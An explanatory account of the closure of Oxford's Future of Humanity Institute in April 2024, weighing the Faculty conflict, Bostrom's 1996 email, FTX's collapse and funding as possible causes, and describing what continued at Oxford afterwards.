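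The letter is some of the best evidence that Oxford was not solely at fault. Cotton-Barratt, who had run one of FHI's main programmes, wrote it during the dispute, while FHI still had a chance to change. Bostrom's reply, as Ough reports it, discusses the damage the letter did but does not answer its criticisms.

During the pandemic, FHI moved to Trajan House, on the outskirts of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The remaining operations staff were badly overstretched, and Singh sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. When she left in June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its size when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty lent it a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of her hours. According to Sandberg, FHI lost the ability to update its own website the same year.

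By then people at Oxford were considering what to do with FHI. A commenter in the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* had contributed to a review of the institute's position in the university before Bostrom's personal controversies of 2023. The commenter described its relations with the Faculty and the university as "already highly dysfunctional".

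## Why did Oxford close the institute in April 2024?

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024 and has never fully explained why. The freeze had begun in 2020, and by the summer of 2022 FHI had already shrunk back to its 2017 size. Many people connected the closure to a scandal over a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996, but that scandal came later, fifteen months before the closure.

### Hopes of a new donor

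That summer FHI's staff still had one reason for optimism. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism and was planning to give away large sums. He was especially interested in longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. People from Trajan House, including some from FHI, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where he was working on these plans. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, told Ough that the mood was "pretty buoyant". Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at FHI since its early years, was apparently one of the few who held back.

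FTX collapsed in November 2022 in a multibillion-dollar fraud that damaged the reputations of those associated with Bankman-Fried. By then FHI was holding fewer seminars, and Hammond felt it was "dying a slow death".

### The email and the investigation

Bostrom sent the email at 23 to the Extropians, an online mailing list for people interested in science fiction and future technology. Members were discussing offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom wrote that he liked blunt and even repugnant statements as long as they were correct, and as an example he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he did not dislike Black people, but he used a racial slur to show how he thought most readers would take the claim.

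Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, found the email in the list's archives. Bostrom heard that someone was looking for embarrassing material and published the email himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, said that it did not represent his views "then or now", and noted that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care can unfairly cause differences in cognitive capacity. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, writing only that it was not his area and that he would leave the question to others.

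The apology caused a second dispute. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of it, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive". Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* reported that the university was investigating and had condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty published a statement saying that it did not moderate its members' opinions but had "no room for hate speech". Its board rejected the views and the language, and the chair sent the statement to every philosophy student. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student of classics and philosophy, told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

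The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI, and a former member of staff called him "an extreme stickler for rules". When his colleagues asked the university about FHI's future, it refused to discuss it with them because that was the director's job. For months, FHI had nobody who could negotiate for it.

The investigation ended on 10 August 2023. In a letter that Bostrom quotes on his website, the university told him "we do not consider you to be a racist". It also accepted that his apology was sincere, and he returned to his official duties. The investigators did refer to "the distress your actions caused". Bostrom chose the extract and left out part of the text, so it may not reflect everything they thought of his conduct.

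### The failed rescue plans

FHI's senior staff had been looking for a way to save the institute throughout these years. They considered at least four plans:

- Bostrom would continue to direct the research, while a chief executive took over the management.
- FHI would join one of Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing.
- FHI would transfer to the Faculty of Physics.
- FHI would leave the university and become independent.

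A chief executive might have repaired some of the damage that Cotton-Barratt described in his resignation letter, because someone other than Bostrom would have dealt with the Faculty. But FHI would still have needed the Faculty's permission to hire people or raise money. The other three plans would have taken FHI out of the Faculty.

Becoming independent was the most obviously workable option, because Dafoe's AI governance team had already done so in 2021. The staff were reluctant to follow because they valued their association with Oxford, whose name helped persuade outsiders to take their work on unusual subjects seriously.

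The two sides discussed the proposed move to Physics, but it went no further. Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected the Philosophy Faculty of sabotaging the move, but he gives no evidence of what the Faculty did. He does not explain why the idea of joining a college failed.

### The end

In late 2023, a few months after Bostrom's return, the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Because FHI relied on short contracts, the Faculty only had to let them run out to close the institute.

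In March 2024 a university IT worker came to Hammond's desk in Trajan House and told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he was not even surprised to hear it from the IT department. Bostrom was abroad, working on a book in an Alpine chalet. He later described the news as a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out".

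On the day of the closure, Sandberg handed in his laptop. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he wrote that it felt like losing part of his "extended mind". Ord organised a gathering at the Holly Bush pub, which staff now call FHI's wake. In his eulogy, he described FHI's closure as "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and might have happened even if any one of them had been absent. He then put the closing statement on FHI's website.

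### What the two sides said

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy". In its statement, it also listed the freeze and the decision on contracts, but did not mention the email, FTX or any mistakes of its own. Sandberg admits some mistakes in his final report, published at the same time.

Oxford's public comments were even shorter. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the university had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, and thanked its researchers for an important contribution (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). In its statement to Ough, the university said it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had closed FHI after doing so. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to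 continue work in the field.

Bostrom says the university privately gave him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university told him it had not. Both answers come from Bostrom's account, but Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him.

### Was it a lack of capacity?

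Sandberg's account independently supports this explanation. He had no wish to excuse the Faculty, but he also cited its limited capacity for hiring to explain why much of the 2018 grant went unspent.

But FHI was much smaller in 2023 than in 2019, so it should have needed less of the Faculty's time. Open Philanthropy had also been willing to pay for administration. And if the Faculty simply could not cope with FHI, a transfer to Physics would have solved that problem.

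Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which would be "a vibrant community for big-picture thinking" about AI. In *the misfit prodigy*, Ough interprets the lab as a replacement for FHI, with new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. The new lab may need far less administration than FHI did. Still, the announcement makes it hard to believe that limited capacity fully explains the closure. It is more likely that the Faculty no longer wanted to use that capacity for FHI.

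This fits with the long conflict between them, the only explanation that covers the whole period. In a blog post published three days after the closure, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had visited FHI twice, suggested how such a conflict might grow. Häggström (2024) wrote that someone who thinks even a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of human extinction is urgent may find it almost perverse to justify the work by ordinary academic standards. Such a person starts to ignore the university's rituals, and relations eventually collapse. Häggström presented this as speculation based partly on his own temperament, but it agrees with what Ó hÉigeartaigh saw from inside.

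### Did the email cause the closure?

The email cannot explain the freeze, the departures of 2021 or the fall in staff numbers, because all of these happened before January 2023. The result of the investigation also makes the email a less likely reason for the closure. A finding against Bostrom would have given Oxford a clear reason to close FHI over the email, but the finding was in his favour.

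The scandal may still have affected the timing. Within about five months of clearing Bostrom, the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts. By then the scandal had kept him away from work for much of the year and hurt FHI's reputation further. It had also given any potential host college or department a reason to hesitate. Oxford's denial, as Bostrom reports it, was about the reason for the decision, so it could have been honest even if FHI had lost its last defenders because of the scandal.

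### Were effective altruism and FTX to blame?

FTX's collapse also came too late to have caused the freeze, which had begun about two years earlier. The collapse probably ended FHI's best hope of a powerful new supporter, although the freeze on fundraising might have prevented FHI from accepting Bankman-Fried's money anyway.

FHI's wider ties with effective altruism are older, since Ord had helped to found the movement. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI's neighbour in Trajan House, told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, apparently out of personal grudges. This is the impression of one person, who was on the movement's side.

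There is also good reason to doubt that these ties were decisive. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same Faculty and also had offices in Trajan House, was at least as close to effective altruism. It employed William MacAskill, the other philosopher usually credited with founding the movement and, according to Cherwell, a friend of Bankman-Fried. If Oxford had been trying to distance itself from effective altruism after FTX, this institute would have been an obvious place to start, yet it stayed open for more than a year after FHI closed.

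### Did FHI run out of money?

Lack of money is the weakest explanation, because FHI never got to spend much of the 2018 grant. It might not have been able to use the rest to pay its existing staff, but the obstacle was permission to hire. Oxford would also have had no reason to stop FHI from raising money if money had been the problem. The freeze might eventually have caused a shortage if the institute had lasted longer.

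### The critics' case

Some critics mainly questioned whether Oxford should have supported FHI's ideas at all. Torres called them a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". On 28 April 2024 the Observer used "eugenics on steroids" in the headline of an article by Andrew Anthony, which described FHI's legacy as toxic and contested. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* called effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits) "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

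Torres and others took Bostrom's email and apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. They thought the email was connected to the institute's work and could not be dismissed as a young man's mistake. They could cite FHI's early research on human enhancement as support.

Bostrom responded to the charge of eugenics in his apology, writing that he did not support it "as the term is commonly understood" and condemning the atrocities committed in its name. He acknowledged that some academics use the word more broadly, for example to include letting parents screen embryos during fertility treatment. He generally favoured giving parents wide choice in such matters, including for some purposes beyond preventing disease.

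Much of the dispute depends on how eugenics is defined. Bostrom supports some practices that a critic of genetic selection would call eugenics, but he rejects coercion and racial doctrine. The charge is also a poor description of FHI's later work, since the institute largely stopped researching enhancement soon after 2010.

Other critics questioned the quality of the research. Cremer, the former research scholar, told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps harmful. She objected to dividing existential risk into separate subjects such as AI and pandemics, and wanted more study of the institutions and incentives that produce danger. FHI's usual answer was that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risks at another think tank, disagreed with Bostrom's picture of a single AI taking over the world,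 but he told Ough in *the misfit prodigy* that FHI had backed its fame with "significant research".

None of these critics produced evidence that Oxford closed FHI because of its ideas, and Oxford praised FHI's contribution when it closed the institute. A low opinion of the work could still have mattered indirectly, by making philosophers less willing to put up with the trouble FHI caused.

### The Global Priorities Institute

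The Global Priorities Institute was still open when Ough compared it with FHI in *Asterisk*, but it closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years.

It was more conventional than FHI. Its researchers worked in the established disciplines of philosophy, economics and psychology, and published many papers in peer-reviewed journals. It held 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, and ran a training programme in economics whose members went on to universities such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. This work was much closer to what Bowerman had called the Faculty's currency.

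The institute gives no reason for its closure on its website and does not complain about the Faculty. It may have lost its funding or key staff, or its members may have decided they could do better elsewhere. By 2025, for example, MacAskill was working at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is not affiliated with the university.

The comparison is now less useful for judging the Faculty, because it no longer proves that an institute of this kind could last there by behaving more conventionally.

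### What continued at Oxford

Oxford predicted that its researchers would continue to work in FHI's field, and some have. Ord, one of FHI's best-known researchers, now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which first funded the institute.

The Physics department, which had once discussed taking FHI in, now has a programme on a similar subject, the long-term effects of AI. The physicist Shivaji Sondhi directs it, and Sandberg is its research lead. Sandberg also holds a position at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. According to the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, the programme holds small discussions and offers briefings to decision-makers. Ord and Bostrom are affiliates.

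The programme lists 14 discussions between February and October 2026. The subjects included the economics of AI, biological design, election security and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. In July David Deutsch, once FutureTech's senior adviser, spoke on the limitations of large language models. Physics was willing to host some of FHI's people and subjects, which suggests that the earlier talks about a transfer were serious, but the programme doesn't show who ended them.

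The prediction was more accurate about the subjects than about the institute. Researchers at Oxford study AI governance and the long-term effects of AI, but the FHI researchers who once shared an office have dispersed. The Physics programme lists only Sondhi and Sandberg as key personnel, whereas FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. Several others work outside the university. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, went to Forethought, where Ord was also involved by 2025, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

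Bostrom did not look for another university post. He told Ough in 2024 that he was "a free man" and had had enough of academia. The Physics programme lists his affiliation as the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. On 13 May 2026 he was the speaker at one of its discussions, on life and purpose after superintelligence.
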